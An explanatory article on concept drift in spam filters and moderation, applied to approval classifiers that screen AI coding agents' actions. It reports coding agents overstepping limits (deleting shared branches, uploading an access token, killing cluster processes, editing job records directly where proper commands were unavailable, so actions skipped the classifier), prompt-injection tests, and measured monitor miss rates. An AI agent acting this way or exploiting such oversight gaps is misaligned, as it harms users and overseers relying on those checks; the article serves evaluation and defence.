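# Concept drift in spam filters and content moderation, and its lessons for learned approval models in AI development

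## What concept drift is, and why filters meet it early

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives, or in which answers are correct, that makes a model trained on older data less accurate. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here "good" and "bad". The email a spam filter receives this month differs from last year's, and a post that a social platform allowed in spring may break its rules by autumn. Operators of spam filters and content moderation systems have worked against this loss of accuracy for more than twenty years. Concept drift now concerns some AI developers too, because they rely on approval models to predict whether the responsible people would approve an AI system's action or result, instead of asking those people each time.

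### Scores, thresholds and errors

Developers build a learned classifier from labelled examples. Each example pairs an item x, such as an email, with the label y that a person gave it, such as "spam". Training produces a function that gives any new item a score, usually an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the item is bad. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every item that scores above it.

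A filter's miss rate is the share of bad items it lets through (false negatives), and its false alarm rate is the share of good items it blocks (false positives). Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. If the scores are accurate probabilities that an item is bad, and one false alarm does as much harm as k misses, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is k/(k + 1). A mail provider that considers blocking a legitimate email ten times worse than letting a piece of spam into the inbox should therefore block only messages that score above about 0.91.

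The base rate is the share of bad items in everything the filter processes. The operator does not set it and often does not know it.

### Inputs, base rate and correct answers

Write P(x, y) for the probability that the next item is x and that its correct answer is y. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define concept drift as any difference in this distribution between two points in a stream of data. That covers some changes that do a model no harm. Splitting the distribution in two helps to tell them apart:

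P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of item is, and P(y | x) how likely an item of that kind is to be bad.

Suppose a user joins a dozen mailing lists, and newsletters that were rare in the training data start to arrive. P(x) has changed, but the same messages still count as spam. Researchers call this virtual drift. The old model may still classify the newsletters correctly if the patterns it learned hold for them too.

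Real drift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct label for the same item changes. A recipient may no longer want offers they once signed up for, or a platform may have rewritten its rules.

The base rate, P(y), does not appear in the formula, but the same distribution also factors as P(y) · P(x | y), where P(x | y) describes what bad and good items each look like. In a pure base-rate change, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not, as when spammers send three times as much of the same spam.

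These changes rarely happen alone. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one factor forces a change in at least one other, because P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y) equal the same joint distribution. If spam triples, P(x) shifts towards spam-like messages, and P(y | x) shifts for ambiguous ones. A short message asking for "assistance" with a bank transfer is more likely to be spam in a month when spam has tripled, even though nobody has changed their mind about what spam is.

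Knowing which change came first still helps, because the repairs differ. After a pure base-rate change, the operator can correct the scores with Bayes' rule instead of retraining, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical tests. Suppose a filter trained on equal amounts of spam and good mail gives a message a score of 0.99, or odds of 99:1 that it is spam. If only 5% of mail is now spam, the base-rate odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19. The message's odds become 99:19, and its corrected score is about 0.84.

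No such calculation exists for cases where the correct answers change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is now a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". Nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. The textbook offers little for such an abrupt change beyond collecting new labels and training from scratch, but if the change is slow, a few more training steps on recent data can be enough.

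### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

On 11 November 2008 two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several major botnets (networks of hijacked computers that sent spam). Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell at once, while legitimate mail held fairly steady. The mix of spam also changed. Before the shutdown, the provider could on some days discard 900,000 messages because they were sent to addresses that did not exist. Afterwards that check caught about 50,000 a day. Blacklists of spam-sending machines also caught disproportionately less. This was sudden drift, caused by the loss of spam that these two simple checks were good at catching, not by spammers learning to evade them.

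In gradual drift, as Cerqueira and colleagues use the term, an old and a new pattern coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share. In incremental drift, the pattern changes continuously, with no distinct old and new versions. Bayram and colleagues add recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern comes back. Whether a predictable return counts as drift depends partly on the definition. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as unforeseeable, which makes the yearly alternation of hot summers and cool winters part of the concept itself. Under either definition, a filter trained only on summer mail is badly prepared for Christmas offers.

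Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how much worse a filter performs when nobody updates it. They trained the same filter on successively older months of one person's mail and tested each version on the most recent month. Their main error measure is the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random piece of spam. It rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to 0.2% with mail about six months old, but was only 0.1% with seven-month-old mail, so the age of the training mail is only a rough guide to how much worse a filter will perform.

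Label delay, the time between a classifier's decision and a trustworthy verdict on it, makes all these patterns hard to see while they happen. An operator who had the right answer to every message within an hour could watch the error rate climb. With a six-week delay, the operator sees a sudden break six weeks after the damage began. A gradual slide is hard to spot among labels from many different weeks, and a seasonal pattern may be over before its labels arrive.

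Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the example of lending, where only accepted applicants reveal whether they repay, so the model's own decisions determine which labels exist. Spam filters have a similar problem with the messages they flag. Recipients notice spam in their inbox, but few search the junk folder for legitimate mail they don't know they were sent, so missed spam comes to light more readily than false alarms.

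Cerqueira and colleagues consider it impractical to monitor performance directly when labels take a long time to arrive. Alternative methods track the inputs or the model's own predictions, which need no labels. These methods can detect a flood of newsletters but not the swap of cats and dogs.

### A base-rate change worked through

Suppose a filter with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate processes 100,000 items at each of three base rates.

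| Base rate | Bad items blocked | Good items blocked | Blocks that are right | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% | 98.8% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 99.0% |

The filter is the same in every row. Precision, the share of its blocks that are right, falls from 99% to 9%, purely because the good items now vastly outnumber the bad ones and 1% of a very large number is still a lot. Overall accuracy rises meanwhile. An operator who watched only accuracy would record a small improvement during a change that left more than nine blocks in ten wrong. (At the lowest base rate, a filter that blocked nothing whatsoever would be 99.9% accurate.)

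Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) separately, since neither has to change when the base rate does. This holds only as long as the bad items still look the same. After McColo they looked different, and a check on non-existent addresses would have shown a change in both the miss rate and the base rate.

Computer security researchers encountered the problem early. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, of which about twenty come from break-ins. If a detector caught all twenty and raised false alarms on about 1 in 100,000 of the other records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody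 would bother to check them.

Email and platform moderation are near opposite ends of the table. According to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*, spam made up 44.99% of the world's email that year. The share stayed around 43.5% for most of the year and reached 52.87% in November. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the increase to real-world events. The Facebook figures cover what remains after enforcement, so the share of everything people post may well be higher.

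At base rates this low, even a very careful system makes many wrong removals relative to its correct ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, but these mistakes affected fewer than one in a thousand of all pieces of content produced. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about a tenth of the rate in the table.

Measured base rates depend on how people label the samples. When the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

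### Live filtering compared with a fixed test

In the early 2000s, researchers commonly treated spam filtering as text classification. They trained a classifier on part of a fixed collection of labelled messages and measured its accuracy on the rest. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that this left out most of what makes filtering hard, and listed the problems a filter has to handle on a working mail account.

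Spam and legitimate mail arrive in unequal shares, and those shares keep changing. Research collections contained anything from 16.6% to 88.2% spam, and in one user's mailbox the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. A change from 80% to 40% spam can reverse which of two filters performs better. Fawcett estimated that, if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, that month's swings covered nearly half of all the conditions under which one might compare two filters. Those swings came from a single mailbox, and Kaspersky's worldwide figures are far steadier. Small streams of mail vary more than large ones, which is a problem for anyone who runs a filter for one person or one team.

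Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A miss is a nuisance, but a false alarm can make an important message disappear without the user noticing. Paul Graham, a programmer who wrote about Bayesian spam filters, thought of false alarms as more like bugs. Yet the relative weights given to the two errors were close to guesswork. Graham counted the words in legitimate mail double. A 2003 data-mining contest capped false alarms at 1% without explanation. In 1998, Sahami and colleagues blocked only messages that scored above 0.999, which by the threshold formula above makes one false alarm as bad as 999 misses. Fawcett argued that only the user knows how bad an error is, so the user should be able to set this in the filter.

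The content changes as well, and less neatly than the division into sudden, gradual and recurring drift suggests. Fawcett counted words in a year of spam. "Free" and "click" came and went all year. The vocabulary of a Nigerian bank-transfer scam appeared in a burst during one week of spring 2002. In April 2003, ads for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards filled inboxes but soon subsided, after which their vocabulary was of little use for spotting spam. Constant, periodic and one-off patterns overlapped, and a filter that discarded old mail too quickly would have lost the constant ones too.

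Finally, senders react to filters. Once filters looked for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra". This is called adversarial drift, and it explains why filters encountered concept drift so early. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, observes that the two aims define each other, since spam is effective if it evades filters and a filter is effective if it recognises spam. Any improvement to a filter therefore gives senders a reason to change what they send, an incentive that is absent when a classifier identifies animals in photos.

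### From hand-written rules to platform moderation

Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so simple rules about message headers were enough to discard it. Filters then began scanning message bodies for telltale phrases. Senders broke up those phrases with stray punctuation and invisible code, as Fawcett describes, and someone had to write a new rule for each new trick.

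Learned filters shifted the work from writing rules to labelling examples. The Bayesian filters that Sahami and colleagues, and later Graham, described use labelled mail to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam, so an operator can update them by supplying newer mail. Hand-written rules remained in use, for example in SpamAssassin, a well-known mail-filtering tool that combined many hand-written tests in a weighted sum. By 2008 the British provider in Clayton's study used blacklists and address checks to reject much of the spam before it reached a commercial content filter.

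Moderation on social platforms is the same kind of task, with two large differences. The base rate for any one type of violation can be hundreds of times lower than in email, and the platform itself defines what counts as "bad" and can change that definition from one day to the next. Meta says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. It now uses large language models alongside its older classifiers, and credits them with closing gaps in enforcement and so cutting adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta has also started to use AI to measure how common violating content is, so it now judges its classifiers partly by measurements from models that can drift too.

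## What approval models do in AI development

An approval model screens the actions of an AI agent much as a moderation classifier screens posts. An agent is a system that works on a task by itself, for instance by running commands and changing files on a programmer's computer. If the approval model predicts approval, the action runs without requiring human review.

### Drexler's proposal

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed approval models as part of a larger account of how AI could automate AI development. The idea came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had remarked that most of what people write is about what somebody did and what others thought of it. A model trained on text such as news, fiction, advice columns, and court records could therefore learn which actions people approve of, which they object to, and where they disagree. Developers would start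 from this general model and add whatever a specific task required.

Drexler suggested updating the model with public challenges in which participants try to "fool the AI". They invent difficult cases, and each wrong prediction becomes a training example. Repeating the challenges regularly would also reveal cases that the model used to get right but now gets wrong. It would not show how common those cases are in practice, because participants look for the hardest ones they can imagine.

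Even a good model would sometimes need human advice. Drexler expected it to predict whether people care about an action more reliably than whether they approve of it, so an agent could consult a person when an action is likely to concern people and the model is unsure of their verdict. An agent can rename a temporary file without asking, since nobody minds either way, but it should ask before deleting a colleague's work. The answer can then improve every copy of the system. This rule can fail when the model is out of date, because a model trained before a change can be confident and wrong, in which case the agent won't ask.

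Drexler also distinguished predicting what people think of an outcome from predicting the outcome itself. An approval model may accurately predict people's opinion of a plan when it has an accurate description of the plan's effects, but still approve an action whose harm nobody foresaw.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Some users switched the checks off. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which hands the decision to a classifier.

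Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from a log of internal incidents that the classifier should prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to do what the user asked but takes steps the user would not have approved.

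Every action follows one of three routes, or tiers:

1. Operations that only read or search run at once, as do actions that the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps the history of every file.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands typed into the system shell, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

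Users can undermine this division with broad rules. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets an agent run almost any program unchecked, so auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

The classifier is a general language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6, that works in two stages. In the first stage, it outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model runs again on the same input, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

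The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue persuasively for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text from a web page. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. With the commands alone, it caught more of them but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

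The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three slots for policy, which an organisation can edit. The template explains how to work out what a command really does and what counts as permission. The slots hold the list of trusted places, the rules on what to block, and the exceptions. By default, the only trusted place is the code repository in use, and more than twenty rules block actions such as mass deletion and disabling logging.

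When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

AI companies use auto mode on their own development work. It is the default for staff at Anthropic, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It stopped an agent there from killing processes on about two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and from making deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of GPUs. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

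### What the first test measured

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused during a session or someone had flagged afterwards. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

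The 17% miss rate comes from nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions of this sort could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If people tend to overlook the same subtle cases as the classifier, the real rate is higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent tried to use a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, although the user had not mentioned one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

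Overeager actions are probably rare, so even with a very low false alarm rate, most of the classifier's blocks could be mistakes. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 good ones, so only about one block in six would be right. False alarms matter less here than in email, where they can hide an important message for good. A blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job and loses only one attempt.

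### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change certain files but cannot reach the network. When it needs to do more, it requests permission. Since April 2026, users have been able to send those requests to Auto-review, a second agent that only approves or denies them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

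The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier did. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's product documentation, lists the reviewer's inputs as user messages, the agent's visible progress notes, relevant commands and their results. The reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing, though it rarely does. It could in principle check who owns job abc123. The extra information also exposes it to text that the agent wrote or that an attacker planted in a file.

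The policy is published, and companies and individual users can adapt it. OpenAI advises them to start from the complete default wording and not to adapt the policy just to approve large numbers of routine requests. If harmless actions keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox's boundaries so that these actions no longer need permission.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have faced 720 interruptions.

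Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's approval rate of about 99% on requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% is roughly a false alarm rate that treats users' clicks as the correct answers. The approval rate measures how rarely the reviewer gets in the way, but not how often it is right, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so OpenAI constructed some. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager cases. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which text planted in a file or web page instructs the agent to do harm. That figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, mainly because the reviewer judged some of those actions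 too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against Codex with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the agent. With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded, compared with 19.03% without a sandbox or reviewer. Many attacks fail because the agent ignores the planted instructions, so the success rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewer and can't be compared with a share of denied requests.

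### Why miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Auto mode's measured miss rate varies even more. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of unauthorised actions went through in an April 2026 test using AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Later that year, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and found much lower miss rates.

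| Test of auto mode | Bad actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, first test | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | the 91 of these that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| Apollo Research, before improvements | synthetic attacks | 12% |
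| Apollo Research, after improvements | synthetic attacks | 7% |

The requests in AmPermBench cover four routine chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Ji and colleagues varied how explicit each request was, how many items it might cover, and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system full of similarly named jobs. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and queue determined which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel. The agent made 253 changes in all, and a language model compared each with the rule. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

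Some unauthorised changes never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files as files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the proper command for removing something, it often edited these records directly. Auto mode treats such edits as ordinary programming and lets them through unchecked. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits of this kind, and 51 of those were unauthorised.

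This gap explains only part of the difference. Without the 51 unscreened edits, the miss rate drops from 81% to 70%, still four times Anthropic's figure. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected overeager actions from everyday work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a correct decision often required knowing who owned what. The results of earlier commands might have shown that, but Anthropic had removed them from the classifier's input. False alarms also rose, to 31.9% of the good actions the classifier judged.

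Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anyone who wants to know how auto mode will perform on their own work should first find out which of their agent's actions skip the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits in the working directory still skip it, except in a list of protected locations. In a project that keeps live server settings in ordinary files, these unscreened edits could be the most dangerous ones.

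A command can have harmful side effects even when the user directly asked for it. In two cases from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. Drexler's distinction predicts this failure, since the user approved of the intended effect and the classifier had no account of the other effects. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approval model a short report of its effects. With the report, the approval model blocked both commands, and the agent then finished both tasks safely.

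### Verdicts as training data, or a written policy

Auto mode and Auto-review both give a general language model a written policy. Developers can also train a model on people's past decisions, as Bayesian spam filters were trained on labelled mail. *Hedwig* (2026), a system for overseeing coding agents, includes a small classifier that learns from each approval or refusal. In a test with simulated users, one "permissive" user had approved 95% of the initial examples. The system inferred that this user wanted fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. Fixed rules required a check for security-sensitive files regardless of the user's inferred preferences.

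How an operator updates an approval model depends on whether the model applies a written policy or was trained on past verdicts. Suppose a company decides that agents may no longer publish code without a second reviewer. If the model applies a written policy, the company can add the rule there, and the next decision will take it into account. A model trained on verdicts needs new examples, and until it has enough of them, the old ones will teach it to approve code that no second reviewer has seen.

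One advantage of past verdicts is that they can reflect preferences nobody has written down, such as which of two similar test servers a team doesn't mind losing. But they also include careless approvals. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Many of the permission approvals were probably reflexive, and in a study with 1,053 paid testers, most approved an obviously dangerous command. A classifier trained on such approvals would learn to approve nearly everything.

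Developers still need some verdicts even when they have a written policy. Anthropic used labelled actions to tune the first stage of its classifier and to test both stages, and those labels can become outdated too. An approval model can also serve as a reward model, which provides the scores for training another model.

### What can go stale

Five things can change after an approval model goes into use, and they affect the two designs differently.

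| What changes | Model trained on verdicts | General model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The examples show an older agent's habits | The rules target an older agent's mistakes |
| Its environment | A command that was safe in the examples now does damage | The list of trusted places is out of date |
| The policy | Old verdicts follow the old rules | The text is wrong until someone edits it |
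| The underlying model | Retraining on a new base model changes some verdicts | A new model interprets the same text differently |
| People's standards | Recent verdicts contradict older ones | The text no longer describes what people want |

Different agents overstep in different ways. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four coding products with six underlying models. In one example, all four products received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file that the fourth left alone. When a team switches products, or its supplier updates the model, the approval model receives a new mix of actions. This is a change in P(x), the input distribution discussed in the previous section, and a supplier's update can cause it without any decision by the team.

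A change in the environment can make a routine command harmful. For example, pushing code to a repository may become a leak once someone makes the repository public. Whether this is real drift depends on what the classifier receives. If the input x contains only the command, the correct answer for the same x has changed. If x also includes whether the repository is public, the correct answer for each x stays the same, and only the mix of inputs has changed. Anthropic has since extended the classifier's input to include whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These additions were among the main changes behind the improvement from 12% to 7% in Apollo's test. An operator may therefore be able to repair some drift by extending the input, without new labels or a new policy.

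Lists of trusted places still need maintenance. If a company moves its data to a new storage service and forgets to update the list, auto mode may block legitimate uploads. An entry for a service the company no longer controls is worse, because data can leak there without a blocked upload to alert anyone to the outdated entry.

The policy that auto mode enforces changes as Anthropic adds default rules. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code began blocking several ways of obtaining a cloud machine's own credentials, and version 2.1.261 began blocking the posting of certain links whose URLs contain the shared content. Two people on different versions can therefore get different verdicts on the same action. A rule can also be lost within a session. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a rule by rereading the message at every check. Long sessions are condensed to save space, and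 the rule no longer applies if that removes the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must hold.

Auto mode's default classifier model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the 17% figure applies to a model that most users no longer run. Something similar probably applies to Auto-review. OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that GPT-5.4, the reviewer in the April tests, would stop being available on 31 August to Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT. A newer model may well be a better judge, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. But a model that is better on average can still make new errors on the cases that matter most to one team. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code users have been able to choose the classifier model themselves, with some exceptions, so a team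 can test a new model before switching to it.

By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users may have come to trust the agent more, or they may have grown tired of approving commands. An operator who wants the approval model to follow people's standards has to know which, but the settings files record only the rules.

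## How spammers and rule-breakers adapt to a filter

Adversarial drift happens because of the filter. A sender tries several versions of a message, sees which ones arrive, and sends more of those, without needing to know how the filter works. The filter's accuracy falls even if the rules and the product being sold stay the same. By contrast, most of the changes that can make an approval model stale, such as a new agent or a rewritten policy, would happen even if nobody used the model.

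### How spammers tested filters

Spammers adapted little to Microsoft's first learned spam filters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) recall in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* that 20 users labelled their mail by hand and that Microsoft then left the filter unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam until filters became common enough for spammers to work around them.

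Spammers could easily open accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's web mail service. Before a campaign, they could send test messages to these accounts until one got past the filter. Some also watched the accounts during the campaign and changed the message when it stopped arriving.

Spammers shifted from tricks that were easy to detect toward ones that could be harder to detect. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with numeric codes that a mail program displays as ordinary letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 spammers had given it up. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible formatting tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to do this, and some were hard to detect.

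Spammers do much worse when they can't see which messages the filter lets through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on a Bayesian filter. The first added random words blindly to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second put a remote image in each message that reported back when the message was displayed. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this attack had found a small set of words that could get spam through. Blocking remote images was enough to stop it.

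Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how much a spammer gains from seeing a filter's verdicts. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, while a maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from good mail. The table gives the number of innocent words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

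| What the spammer can use | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no verdicts | 112 words | 149 words |
| Verdicts on a few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Verdicts on more than 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It also held up better against guesses from public word lists. But it was much easier to beat once the spammer could see its verdicts, because it gave some innocent words very large weights. An operator who compared the two filters on ordinary test mail would have chosen the one more vulnerable to probing.

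Giving some wrong verdicts on purpose would not have helped much, since a spammer can repeat a test and average the results. The number of tests needed matters more. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Spam brought in enough money to pay for a lot of testing. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised had worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year.

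Operators can make spammers' testing harder by revealing less about how the filter scores mail, but honest users lose that information too. *The War Against Spam* (2007), by Google's Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, notes that Gmail could sort the junk folder by spam score, which would encourage users to look there for legitimate mail. This order would also show spammers how close each test message had come to the inbox.

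### What each trick did to the filter's evidence

Spammers could evade filters that scored individual words by breaking those words up with stray punctuation or hidden tags, because the filters had no scores for the fragments. Some filters then began removing the punctuation and tags before scoring the text and, as Fawcett describes, counting them as evidence of spam. A disguise therefore worked only while it was unfamiliar or hard to distinguish from normal formatting.

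Spammers could keep the incriminating words in a message and offset their scores by adding innocent text. In Lowd and Meek's tests, random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. The words that helped a message pass were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam.

Moving the text into an image removed the words altogether. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe the exchange that followed:

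1. Spammers linked to an image stored on the web, and many providers blocked most such images.
2. Spammers put the image inside the message, and filter makers began to recognise copies of known images.
3. Spammers varied each copy slightly, or cut the image into pieces that the mail program put back together.

Software that reads text in images was too slow for mail servers at the time, and probably not accurate enough against deliberate distortion.

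Many researchers turned to evidence that is harder for spammers to change, especially the network address of the sending machine. Spammers then had to pay for new addresses, but these were cheap. At least one botnet operator rented out hijacked computers for $3 each per month. Proof of identity did not reliably separate spammers from legitimate senders either. SenderID, a standard released in 2004, lets a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names. At first, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register a new domain and pass the check.

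### False verdicts in the training data

Spammers also attacked the labels that filters learn from. Web mail providers get these labels when users click "spam" or "not spam", and Google used the clicks to calculate each sender's reputation. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of such votes at a large provider. Spammers used programs to log in to hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept the sending addresses in good standing for longer. The paper's detection method found 1.1 million accounts that may have been hijacked for this purpose, with a false alarm rate of 0.17%.

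In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer over a similar scheme at Hotmail, according to Virus Bulletin (2010), a computer security publication. An associate of the spammer said the messages were not spam, because many users had moved them out of the junk folder. Microsoft alleged that phony accounts had moved them.

In the earlier formula, disguised words change P(x), the mix of messages that arrive. False votes don't change the messages or the correct answers, but they corrupt the filter's estimate of P(y | x). They can have a large effect because few people search their junk folder, which makes honest "not spam" votes scarce.

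An attacker can also poison training data without casting a vote. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who put common English words into spam that a filter would later train on. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more good mail. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

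A filter that trains on its own classifications has a similar weakness. Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 junk messages to such a filter, each containing a different made-up word. This diluted the statistics for real spam words, and the share of spam caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%. The attack was impractical because it took that much mail to get about a hundred extra spam messages through, and it fails if the filter does not train on its own classifications.

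### Evasion as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a mathematical game between a classifier and an adversary. Each message consists of features, such as whether a certain word occurs. The classifier gains utility from each correct verdict and loses it from each error. It may also lose utility by measuring a feature, although for email this loss is close to zero.

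G is the spammer's gain from getting a message delivered that the filter would otherwise block, and Wᵢ is what the spammer gives up by changing feature i. Wᵢ includes any damage to the message's purpose, since a spammer won't alter an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product.

A naive Bayes filter blocks a message if its total score is above the threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

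minimise the sum of Wᵢ over all changed features, such that the score falls by at least (score of x − threshold)

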